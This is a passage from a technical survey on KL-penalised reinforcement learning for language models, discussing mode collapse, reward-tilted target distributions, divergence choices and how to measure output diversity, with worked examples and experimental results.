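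Their language-model experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one in their title. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. Because the rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's ratio at every β, so it also favours 1. At least some of the collapse was therefore a failure to reach the target, since a run that settled on 2 cannot have matched it. A run that settled on 1 matched it only if the base model hardly ever wrote 2.

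The remedy is to change the target. It picks the passing text with the highest base probability as an anchor z, and gives every other passing text x a reward of r(z) + β log(a(z)/a(x)). All passing texts then have the same probability under the new target. In the experiment, many runs learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often. On a set of creative prompts for a chat model, the reversed-penalty version averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for both the base model and GRPO. A model trained this way is not meant to keep the base model's proportions, so measuring its distance from the original p would count an intended change as an error.

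The abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026, also called *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, gives a more careful account of the KL direction, in which the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

### Full support is a weak guarantee

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse and the model cannot end up deterministic or confined to a few outputs. The paper reasons that if the base model gives every output some probability, the penalised optimum does too, because exp(r/β) is never zero.

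The mathematics is correct, but nonzero probability is a very weak form of coverage. In the four-answer example at β = 0.01, the target gives A a probability of about 10^−60, so no one would ever see it in practice. Even a collapsed language model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) show in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* how little the guarantee excludes. They group a model's solutions into strategies and prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to β, the penalised optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. With two strategies that are equally likely under the reference model, a gap of 4.6β is enough to put 99 per cent of the probability on the better one. The theorem doesn't apply to ties, where the gap is zero. Both results describe the optimum, so neither establishes where training will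 stop.

### Dymetman's account of pass/fail rewards

With a pass/fail reward, the target approaches the filtered base model as β shrinks, so it can be as varied as the base model's own correct answers. If the base model passes with probability A₁, the TVD between the tilted and filtered targets is simply the tilted target's failure rate,

(1 − A₁) / (1 − A₁ + A₁ exp(1/β)).

At A₁ = 0.25 and β = 0.02, this is less than one in 10^21. Dymetman also proves that the forward KL from the filtered target to the tilted one falls to zero, so a broad target exists at small β. His argument concerns why the trained model does not reach it.

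It starts from the difference between two models under the penalised objective:

J(π′) − J(π) = (pass rate of π′ − pass rate of π) − β [KL(π′‖a) − KL(π‖a)].

As β shrinks, the objective's second term matters less and the objective depends mostly on the pass rate. In an example with five outputs, three of which pass, one model passes 93 per cent of the time and has a TVD of 0.07 to the filtered target. Another passes 98 per cent of the time, mostly with a single output, and has a TVD of 0.54. Given the example's probabilities, the second model scores higher on the objective once β is below about 0.064.

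This would be harmless if the network could represent the filtered target, which passes every time and beats both. But a real network may be unable to. A model that chooses one token at a time can easily write one memorised correct text, but to spread probability over all correct texts in the right proportions, each token choice must account for which endings will pass. If the network can't represent the target, then among the distributions it can represent, those with the highest pass rates may cover very few texts. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction and tests it on a case small enough to compute exactly.

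Each text in his experiment has three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of three, and passes if its first and last tokens match. Of the 27 possible texts, 9 pass. In the base model, the third token can depend on both earlier tokens, and about 35 per cent of the model's texts pass. The trained model is a bigram model, so each token depends only on the one before it, and the last token cannot depend directly on the first. Training follows the exact gradient of J, without sampling, for 8,000 steps from the base model's starting point.

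| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 texts |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

The filtered target has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At the smallest β, the trained model passes nearly every time but has a TVD of about 0.67 and a forward KL of about 6.3 to that target. Other bigram models get much closer. One has a TVD of 0.37, and another has a forward KL of about 1.0.

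A comparison over eight random base models gives the same result. The first row below shows penalised training at β = 0.02, and the second shows the bigram model with the lowest forward KL. All figures are means.

| | Pass rate | TVD to filtered target | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised training | 0.996 | 0.70 | 5.86 |
| Best by forward KL | 0.43 | not reported | 0.95 |

The bigram model with the best TVD averaged 0.36. The relation between pass rate and distortion in the section on acceptance rates implies that failing texts account for at least 0.84 of the second model's 0.95 nats of distortion. Discarding those texts would take about 2.3 draws per accepted text and leave at most about 0.11 nats. Filtering would remove almost none of the distortion in the model that passes 99.6 per cent of the time.

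Two things happen as β falls in this experiment, and only one results from the network's limits. A bigram model that always passes can write at most three different texts, because if two first tokens could lead to the same second token, the third token could not match both. Near-perfect reward therefore forces the model to drop at least six of the nine passing texts. For the first base model, those texts hold about half of the target's probability.

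The model did not have to narrow further, from three texts to one. A bigram model can write 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions, and among models that always pass, J is highest for the one closest to the base model. From the reported figures, 000 makes up about 33 per cent of the filtered target and the three texts together make up about 51 per cent. The three-text model's J is therefore higher by β log(0.51/0.33), or about 0.44β, for every β. At β = 0.01 the difference is about 0.004 on a reward scale of 0 to 1, which was too small to keep gradient ascent from stopping at the one-text model.

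Dymetman's control experiment fits this interpretation. He also trained a model that sees both earlier tokens and so can represent the target exactly. This model still collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Gradually lowering β may therefore help even when a larger network would not.

Measuring only TVD could have hidden the problem. Around β = 0.2 to 0.5, TVD to the filtered target falls temporarily because the model moves probability from failing to passing texts, as in the table at the start of this section. Forward KL rises throughout because the probability of some passing texts is already falling toward zero.

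### Four training objectives for the same target

If reverse KL is partly responsible, then training with another divergence towards the same target should help. Go and colleagues tested this with f-DPG, which samples texts from the model and makes each one more or less likely according to a signal computed from the ratio p(x)/π(x). Objectives differ only in the formula for this signal. The last two columns give the signal's value for answers A and C if f-DPG were applied to the concentrated model, leaving out constants that don't affect the average update.

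| Objective | Signal | A (ratio 25) | C (ratio 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 25 | 0.26 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 3.2 | −1.4 |
| TVD | +½ if p > π, otherwise −½ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 2.6 | −0.5 |

Forward KL responds very strongly to neglected texts, which makes its updates noisy because such texts are rare in the samples. Reverse KL can penalize texts that the model writes too often without limit, so it drives the model away from regions where the target is low. Jensen–Shannon penalizes these texts more mildly. All four can respond to a neglected text only if it is sampled.

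Most of the experiments used the smallest GPT-2 and measured all four divergences for every objective. Overall they covered thirteen tasks:

- **Sentiment.** The reward was the log probability that a classifier called the text positive, with β = 0.1. Training on reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest reward, but it failed to reduce the other three divergences and had low entropy. The other objectives reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.
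- **Required words.** Texts had to contain a word such as "amazing" or "restaurant". For the strict filter, reverse KL is infinite and cannot be used. The original forward KL method did worst, even when judged by forward KL, and this was also true for the tilted version of the target.
- **Group properties.** One target required half the biographies to be about women and all of them to be about science. Reverse KL training did best here, apparently with some loss of entropy. Another target aimed to reduce a difference in how favourably texts described Muslims and Christians. The base model was already close to it, and the TVD method did poorly because its signal jumps between two values instead of fading near the target.
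- **Summaries and code.** Summaries had to name only people and things that appeared in the source, and code had to compile. On the summaries, Jensen–Shannon again came closer to the target than forward KL.

For a given target, the same one or few objectives usually came out best by every divergence, whichever divergence they were trained on. Sentiment was the main exception. The ranking changed between targets, so the results don't support a general rule that forward KL training preserves the distribution better. They show, however, that training on one divergence can leave the others high, as Zhao and colleagues' results for PPO and DPG also suggested. In the sentiment task, the ranking stayed the same as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

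Go and colleagues also ran a test in which the trained network had the same architecture as the target and could represent it. Reverse KL training lost entropy sharply at first, then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. Forward KL training still lagged, and its signals were very noisy. These results suggest that the network's limits caused the lasting loss of coverage elsewhere, and that noise caused forward KL's poor results. The recovery contrasts with Dymetman's control experiment, where a model that could represent the target did not recover. His β was much smaller, which leaves only a weak pull back towards the dropped texts.

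### An experiment to separate the explanations

Training a penalised model to completion can't distinguish the argument about narrow targets from the argument about expected return, because both imply the same final distribution, p. One describes the optimum as a balance between two pressures, and the other describes its shape.

Changing β alone doesn't separate the causes either, because it changes the target and the optimisation problem together. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model with six penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.3. On a planning task, the model trained with the strongest penalty scored 0.93 on an index of solution diversity, close to the initial model's 0.91, and solved 82.5 per cent of problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model trained with the same penalty solved only 20.7 per cent,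 compared with 81.6 per cent for a method that rehearses earlier correct solutions.

The second result might mean that training failed or that the model matches the target, and only measuring its distance from the target could show which. With a penalty on whole texts, β = 0.3 multiplies the weight of correct answers by about 28. If the initial model solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the target would solve it about 2.7 per cent of the time, and would have about a 20 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

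*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero throughout, so any collapse must come from the flat reward objective and not from the penalty. With β at zero, however, there is no tilted target to measure against unless we choose one.

A decisive experiment would need a task with several equally rewarded correct answers and a base model that finds them often enough for rejection sampling to produce exact samples from the target. The experimenter would train a model in the usual way, use those samples to estimate its forward KL to the target, and then change one thing at a time while holding the target fixed.

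| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model is narrow, but its forward KL to the target is small | The target is narrow |
| It is far from the target, and forward KL training brings the same network much closer | Reverse KL with a limited network |
| It is far from the target, but stays close if training starts from a model already fitted to target samples | The path taken by the optimiser |

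Researchers could repeat the first and third tests with slightly unequal rewards. If a narrow model then matches its new target, the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues explains the change. If the model is already far from the target with equal rewards, changing β or the penalty's direction will not by itself show why. The bigram study includes versions of the second and third tests, but for only 27 texts.

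### Both KL directions in a larger model

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both directions of KL while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They first trained the model without a KL penalty until its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked. Further training would have kept raising the reward while lowering that score. They then resumed training from the peak with a KL penalty, using the peak model as the reference instead of the original base model.

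With β between 0.001 and 0.1, the score improved briefly and then fell. With β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. After 100 further steps, a larger β had greatly reduced KL(π‖reference), the direction the penalty acts on. KL(reference‖π) had fallen much more slowly and remained far higher. The researchers interpret this as mode collapse, meaning that the model wrote little that was unlikely under the reference but had stopped writing much of what the reference writes.

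Both quantities are distances to the reference model, so neither measures fidelity to the tilted target. Even for a perfectly faithful model the two directions would differ, because such a model writes fewer wrong answers than the reference. Take a problem that the reference solves half the time, with a pass/fail reward and a penalty on whole texts:

| β | KL(target‖reference) | KL(reference‖target) |
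|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 49.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

A large gap between the directions therefore does not prove collapse. But the trend in the experiment differs from the one in this table. For a faithful model, raising β should reduce the second direction faster than the first, but the reverse happened in the experiment. This is indirect evidence of a departure from the target. The runs were short, the training penalty applied to individual tokens, and no one estimated the distance to p itself.

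Their intervention, ARMOR, gives some support to the idea that lost coverage caused the damage. It includes one correct answer from the reference model in each group of sampled answers, and so keeps established solutions in the training data. This change alone stopped the decline. Combined with a change to the objective that mixes the two models' probabilities, it raised the AIME24 score from 37.1 to 43.0 per cent over 200 further steps. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose only from 55.8 to 56.5 per cent. Both results come from versions selected by their AIME24 score, but the average score on AIME25, which was not used for selection, also rose, from 15.2 to 18.1 per cent.

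## What do diversity measures add?

Diversity measures summarise how varied a model's outputs are. Most need only a sample of texts, not probabilities or an estimate of Z, so researchers can use them when they can't calculate KL divergence. They can show that a model's outputs have become less varied even though its reward is excellent, but we can use them to judge how closely the model matches the target only if we know how diverse the target is.

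### The main measures

Entropy is the average of −log π(x) over the model's texts:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x).

Entropy is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and log K for one that spreads its probability evenly over K answers. A related measure, the Gini–Simpson index, is 1 − Σ π(x)², the probability that two independently sampled answers differ.

Other measures compare the words in a sample. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences (n-grams) divided by the total number of n-grams. The texts "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75.

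Self-BLEU scores each text against the others with BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and averages the results. A high average means low diversity. BLEU calculates the share of a text's n-grams (sequences of n words) that also appear in the reference texts, for several values of n. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and penalises short texts. If BLEU uses only one- and two-word sequences, each text about the cat scores √(2/3 × 1/2) = 0.58.

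Neither measure recognises paraphrases. Embedding-based measures do so better, because a neural network first turns each text into a vector that reflects its meaning. The simplest is the average distance between pairs of vectors. The Vendi score puts the similarities between n texts into a matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the texts are unrelated (s = 0), 1 if they are identical (s = 1) and 1.38 if s = 0.8, so it works as an effective number of different texts.

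NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, uses a classifier to decide which answers are essentially the same and counts the distinct groups. If group c has probability π_c, the expected count in k draws is Σ [1 − (1 − π_c)^k]. In the four-answer example, with each answer as its own group:

| Model | Entropy | Gini–Simpson | Distinct answers in 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.21 | 0.66 | 3.4 |
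| Target | 1.39 | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| Close | 1.37 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| Concentrated | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

When a program can check the answers, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, an unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53.

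On a single problem, pass@k depends only on the pass rate A, since it equals 1 − (1 − A)^k. A model that writes the same correct proof every time therefore has a perfect pass@k, although many papers treat pass@k at large k as a measure of diversity. The measure does detect uneven success across problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50 per cent, while one that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent.

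### The target's diversity as the reference

The natural temptation is to compare a trained model's diversity with the base model's, or to treat more as better. Both can be wrong, because the target's diversity depends on β:

| β of the target | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Infinite (the base model) | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Near 0 | 0.69 |

At β = 1 the target is more varied than the base model, because the tilt cancels the base model's preference for A. A trained model that kept the base's entropy of 1.21 would be slightly too narrow. When β is near zero, the target's entropy is 0.69, and a model with an entropy of 1.21 must still be giving low-reward answers. With a pass/fail reward, some of the base model's variety comes from wrong answers, and a model that matches the target should lose that variety.

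We can estimate the target's diversity from base-model texts by counting each text in proportion to its importance weight, exp(r(x)/β). Suppose we sample eight answers from the base model and get A four times, B twice, and C and D once each. At β = 1, the weights of A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 4 and 4, so each answer's count times its weight is 4. The estimated shares are therefore all one quarter, and the estimated entropy is 1.39, the correct value.

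Long texts almost never repeat, so we can't count them like this. Their entropy under the target is

H(p) = log Z − E_p[log P(x)],

and the same weights give the average over the target. For a measure based on pairs, such as average embedding distance, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights.

Distinct-n and Self-BLEU need an unweighted set of texts. Rejection sampling from the base model can provide one for the target. We then calculate the measure on this set and on an equally large set from the trained model. Drawing texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights, works less well because duplicates look like low diversity. Even if all n weights are equal, n draws contain only about 63 per cent of the texts. If a few texts carry most of the weight, any of these estimates can make the target look less diverse than it is.

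### How the measures mislead

Noise raises diversity, so a model can match the target's entropy without matching its distribution. Suppose the target is the base model filtered to C and D, with an entropy of 0.69. Sampling the concentrated model at a temperature of 1.8, which raises each probability to the power 1/1.8 and renormalises, increases its entropy from 0.17 to 0.70. But the model then gives C 81 per cent of the time and each of the other answers 6 per cent, and its TVD to the target is 0.44.

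Training can produce the same effect. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to give varied answers, compares several such methods on Qwen3-8B. When the task was to propose future research papers, one of the other methods, DARLING, raised the average embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.54, the highest in its group, but the quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33. When the new method rewarded only diversity, it achieved the highest diversity of any version tested, but accuracy collapsed. The full method penalises long answers and changes of language, since a model can use either to raise its diversity score.

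Diversity measures also depend on text length and sample size. A source that chooses evenly among 1,000 words has an expected distinct-1 of 0.95 in a sample of 100 words and 0.10 in a sample of 10,000. Whole-text entropy usually grows with length because each additional token adds uncertainty.

Averaging entropy per token removes the direct effect of length, but a model can still have high token entropy if it varies its wording while repeating the same approach. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distilled models had higher token entropy than models trained with GRPO on science questions, yet gained less from extra attempts. On a path-finding task, token entropy could not distinguish ordinary GRPO from a version with a diversity reward, although the version with the reward used more kinds of route.

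Comparing category shares also introduces a bias, because even a perfect sampler won't match the target shares exactly in a finite sample. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) simulated this bias for the Jensen–Shannon divergence in *MaD-RL*. With five equally likely categories, a perfect sampler's divergence averaged 0.017 nats for 32 answers and 0.0006 for 800. Both values are close to a standard approximation, (K − 1)/(8n) for K categories and n answers.

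The bias in TVD is larger. In the four-answer example, a perfect sampler has an average measured TVD of 0.15 after 20 draws, which is more than the close model's true TVD of 0.10. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting a perfect sampler's expected TVD for the same number of draws, and calls the result excess TV.

Two models with the same diversity can also favour different answers. A model that gives A 97 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent each has the same entropy as the concentrated model, which favours C. The reason this matters is clear from

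KL(π‖p) = −H(π) − E_π[log p(x)].

Entropy gives only the first term of the reverse KL. If the target is uniform, the second term is the same for every model, and the reverse KL equals the target's entropy minus the model's. For the concentrated model, this is 1.39 − 0.17 = 1.22 nats. At β = 0.5 the target is no longer uniform, and the reverse KL is 0.86 nats for the model that favours C and 2.20 nats for the one that favours A.

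### Precision and coverage in theorem proving

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start from an explicit target and vary the divergence used in training. For each problem, the target is the base model restricted to correct answers. They argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly reduces reverse KL, a cause discussed in the previous section, and they replace it with the family of α-divergences:

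D_α(π, p) = [1 − Σ π(x)^α p(x)^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α)), for α between 0 and 1.

This divergence approaches forward KL as α falls to 0 and reverse KL as α rises to 1. When α is below 1, it stays finite even if some of the model's outputs fail the filter.

They also prove how the pass rate A enters. If π′ is the trained model after filtering, then

D_α(π, p) = (1 − A^α)/(α(1 − α)) + A^α D_α(π′, p).

The first term comes from failures and the second from distortion among passing texts. At α = 0 this becomes the relation between pass rate and forward KL from the section on acceptance rates. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit for any model that sometimes fails, so the pass rate determines the ranking almost by itself. For the filter that passes C and D:

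| Model | Pass rate | α near 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 1.39 | 2.00 | 7.92 |
| Close | 40% | 0.92 | 1.47 | 6.24 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The same concentrated model is the farthest from the target under one divergence and the closest under another, so a distance from the target is hard to interpret without knowing which divergence was used.

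The training method, α-DPG, applies the f-DPG algorithm of Go and colleagues to this family. Apart from a constant factor, the signal for each answer is (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1. A correct proof that the model writes ten times too rarely gets a signal of 9 at α = 0 but only 0.002 at α = 0.999. At α = 0.999, all correct proofs receive nearly the same signal, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. Training was unstable at low α, so Kruszewski and colleagues capped the signal at 10, which limits how strongly training can favour the rarest correct proofs.

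The experiments used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal mathematical proofs. The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which has 7 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems, held back 200 for testing, and sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. They call pass@1 "precision" and pass@256 "coverage". They also measured the entropy of the premises (the lemmas and earlier theorems) that the proofs use.

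| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
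| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 2.59 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Raising α generally increases precision and reduces coverage. Near α = 1 the results resemble those of GRPO, as the theory predicts. Plain GRPO does much better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 16. GRPO made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but it failed to solve some others in 256 attempts, though the base model could solve them. With α = 0.25, only three problems that the base model could solve went unsolved.

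The coverage differences are small in absolute terms. Each test problem counts for half a percentage point, so the best α-DPG model solved 177 problems, the base model 173 and plain GRPO 162. GRPO with a strong KL penalty solved 174, and its pass@1 was only 1.3 points below that of α-DPG with α = 0.25. An ordinary KL penalty can therefore recover much of the coverage that plain GRPO loses. The evidence that a different divergence does better still is modest and comes from one base model and one kind of task.

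The filtered target has no trade-off between precision and coverage. It succeeds every time on any problem that the base model can solve, so a model that matched it perfectly would score 100 per cent on both. The trade-off is between two ways in which trained models fail to match the target. Forward KL is especially large on lost problems, which the base model can solve but the trained model no longer solves. If none of 256 independent samples passes, the pass rate is below about 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so forward KL on that problem is above 4.4 nats.

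The premise entropies are harder to interpret because they cover all 256 generated proofs, so failed attempts add to the base model's score. The fall from 4.14 to 3.87 at α = 0.25 might reflect a loss of valid approaches or just fewer failed proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues do not report premise entropy among the base model's correct proofs, which would settle this. Calculating it would need little extra computation, since more than half of the base model's sampled proofs were correct.

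Training needed only a rough estimate of the target's normalising constant, Z. The team estimated Z for each problem from four sampled proofs, and using 128 base-model samples instead gave no clear improvement. Measuring the distance to the target would require a more precise estimate.

### Diversity loss in self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has been given a correct answer. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in four sciences. For Qwen3-8B, average pass@1 was similar, at 72.7 per cent for self-distillation and 71.9 per cent for GRPO, but self-distillation had a lower pass@16, at 78.7 per cent against 83.6 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation was 7 points higher than GRPO on pass@1 and 8.5 points lower on pass@16.

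Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so the path-finding task tests it more directly. Each graph has several valid routes to the goal, and each route passes through words from a different category, such as birds or fruits. The researchers counted the categories that appeared in 64 answers. Self-distilled models used the fewest categories, and they failed almost completely on altered graphs in which the easy routes no longer reached the goal.

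The student's diversity stayed low even when the copy was given correct answers from other, more diverse models as demonstrations. A possible reason is that this method has a different ideal end point, as the first section mentioned. The copy gives higher probability to answers that resemble the demonstration, so the probabilities of two equally correct answers no longer have the same ratio as in the base model. Diversity measures alone cannot distinguish this cause from a failure of optimisation.

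### Checking shares of named attributes

Comparing the shares of specific attributes is more informative than comparing a single diversity score, because it shows which outputs are missing. It also gives a lower bound on the mismatch between the full distributions, because grouping texts into categories can never increase a KL divergence or TVD. If we group A with B and C with D, the concentrated model's reverse KL to the target at β = 1 is 0.60, about half the true value of 1.22, because the grouping hides that the model gives C more probability than D.

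MaD-RL uses such shares as a training signal. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, sorts them into categories, and rewards answers from categories that appear less often than requested. Kulkarni and colleagues tested rewards based on four measures of mismatch: squared error, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. Qwen3-4B had to solve mathematics problems in five natural languages and programming problems in five programming languages. One target gave all five languages equal shares, and the other excluded two and gave the remaining three equal shares.

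Qwen3-4B originally used English or Python almost exclusively, so the researchers first fine-tuned it until its answers were spread fairly evenly across languages. Training on correctness alone then made the model concentrate on Chinese for one set of mathematics problems and Spanish for another, and largely return to Python for programming.

MaD-RL kept the shares close to the requested ones. With equal shares as the target, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence was below 0.008 nats on both mathematics sets. The target with two exclusions was harder to match, especially for programming, where reverse KL achieved 0.006 and squared error 0.095. Reverse KL fitted best in five of the six comparisons, but forward KL did best in a simpler test without a correctness reward. Compared with training on correctness alone, matching the shares lowered pass@1 by between 1.2 and 8.5 percentage points.

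The requested shares differ from those of a reward-tilted target. If the base is the original Qwen3-4B, a model that matched the target would still write almost everything in English. If the base is instead the fine-tuned model, filtering for correct answers would favour the languages in which it succeeds more often. On GSM8K, the easier mathematics set, it got 60.5 per cent of its Hindi answers right. Assuming it used each language a fifth of the time on every problem, at least 12 per cent of the filtered target's answers would be in Hindi. A model that had collapsed onto Chinese would miss this target, and a model with exactly equal shares might miss it too.

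The method also can't easily recover a lost category. If every answer in a group has the same category, all receive the same reward for matching the shares, and subtracting the group average reduces that reward to zero. The model then gets no signal to produce the missing category again. In some runs, a requested category fell below 2 per cent of answers.

*Forty Shades of Blue* rewards diversity without naming the categories. Its method, MoDA, prompts one model with six numbered roles, such as "You are role 1", and rewards each role's answer for its distance from the nearest of the other five answers. An answer earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. On open-ended prompts, the model's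 Vendi score rose from 1.8 to 4.4. Users can leave out the role for questions with a single correct answer. Without a role, average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent.

These results show that variety and accuracy can improve together, but they don't measure fidelity to a target distribution. A target tilted from Qwen3-8B might be much less varied than MoDA's answers. One could measure fidelity by treating the six roles as a mixture and averaging their probabilities for each text x to get the π(x) used in the usual formulas.

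### Is a spread-out target worth matching?

A user who wants one best answer may have no use for a faithful distribution. Some researchers object more generally that the best action is not random, and that people who want variety should include it in the reward. They see staying close to the base model as a stopgap until better rewards are available.

This is partly an objection to a particular choice of β, since a small β already gives a narrow target when one answer has a clearly higher reward than the rest. The disagreement is about cases where several answers have similar rewards, or where a larger β keeps probability on lower-reward answers.

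One reply is that people often sample more than once. Suppose exactly one of two approaches will solve a problem, and the first has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one. A model that always tries the first succeeds 60 per cent of the time, however many attempts it makes. A model that chooses at random succeeds 50 per cent of the time in one attempt and 94 per cent in four. However, a system that remembers its failures would try the first approach, then the second, and always succeed within two attempts. Randomness is therefore useful mainly when attempts are independent, for example when they run in parallel. In the Lean experiments, plain GRPO did better than the base model with a single attempt but worse with more than about 16.

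MaD-RL and MoDA show that the reward can include variety. But someone then has to choose the categories or the distance measure, and training will exploit the weaknesses of that choice.

Uncertainty about the reward is a better argument for a larger β, which makes the target less sensitive to errors in the reward, than for randomness. Suppose the reward model has overrated either C or D, with equal chances, and the overrated answer's true reward is zero. The concentrated model's true mean reward is then 1.35 or 0.02, as in the earlier example, which averages 0.69. A model that splits its answers evenly between C and D gets 0.69 in both cases. Spreading the answers doesn't improve the expected result, but it prevents the same error from appearing in nearly every answer to every user.

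The objection fails for uses that need a population of outputs, such as simulated survey respondents or synthetic data. If 60 per cent of a population agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" has a TVD of 0.4 from that population, even though "agree" is the most likely answer. Arabi and colleagues show that ordinary models do badly at such tasks. When they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for a coin toss with a 0.5 per cent chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 68 per cent. Choosing the best temperature for each target removed only 19 per cent of the excess TV on types of distribution that were new to the model. Training with a reward based on outcome frequencies removed 36 per cent on the same targets. It removed 80 to 92 per cent on test prompts for two tasks included in training, opinion surveys and draws from an urn.

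In these uses, the population being simulated determines the right distribution. A reward-tilted target matches it only if the base model already had the right proportions among equally rewarded answers, or if the reward corrects them. The coin example shows how wrong a model's initial proportions can be, and a model that preserved them would simulate the population poorly.

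## How can this be measured for a large model that writes long answers?

The most reliable measurements so far come mostly from texts of about 30 tokens or fewer. A model that reasons through a math problem may write 10,000 tokens. Some of the estimators stop working at that length, but others don't depend on length. A pass/fail reward also makes the measurement much easier.

### How differences add up

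The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small differences between two models accumulate along the answer:

| KL per token | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |

A million samples are enough for a gap of 13.8 nats under the exponential rule. If two models differ by 0.01 nats per token, they reach that gap after about 1,400 tokens. After 10,000 tokens the gap is 100 nats, and the estimate would need about 10^43 samples.

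Only estimates that exponentiate a log ratio between the two models fail in this way. KL(π‖a) is an average of log ratios. If their standard deviation is 30 nats, 1,000 answers give a standard error of about 1 nat, which is good enough for an average of 100 nats. Estimating Z from the base model's answers also avoids the problem, because their weights, exp(r(x)/β), don't depend on length. As answers get longer, the trained model becomes useless as a proposal long before the base model does, unless high-reward answers are very rare.

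Papers often divide KL by length, which can hide important differences. Suppose two methods solve a problem and the target uses each of them half the time. A model that always uses the first method, but otherwise writes exactly as the target does, has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. Over 10,000 tokens that is 0.00007 nats per token, far less than the effect of a slight change in phrasing. Forward KL or a count of the methods used would reveal that the second method is missing.

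There are also two ways to average the per-token log ratio across answers. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and a log ratio of 10 nats, and another has 10,000 tokens and a log ratio of 100 nats. The mean of the two per-token values is 0.055 nats per token, but the total log ratio divided by the total number of tokens is 0.011.

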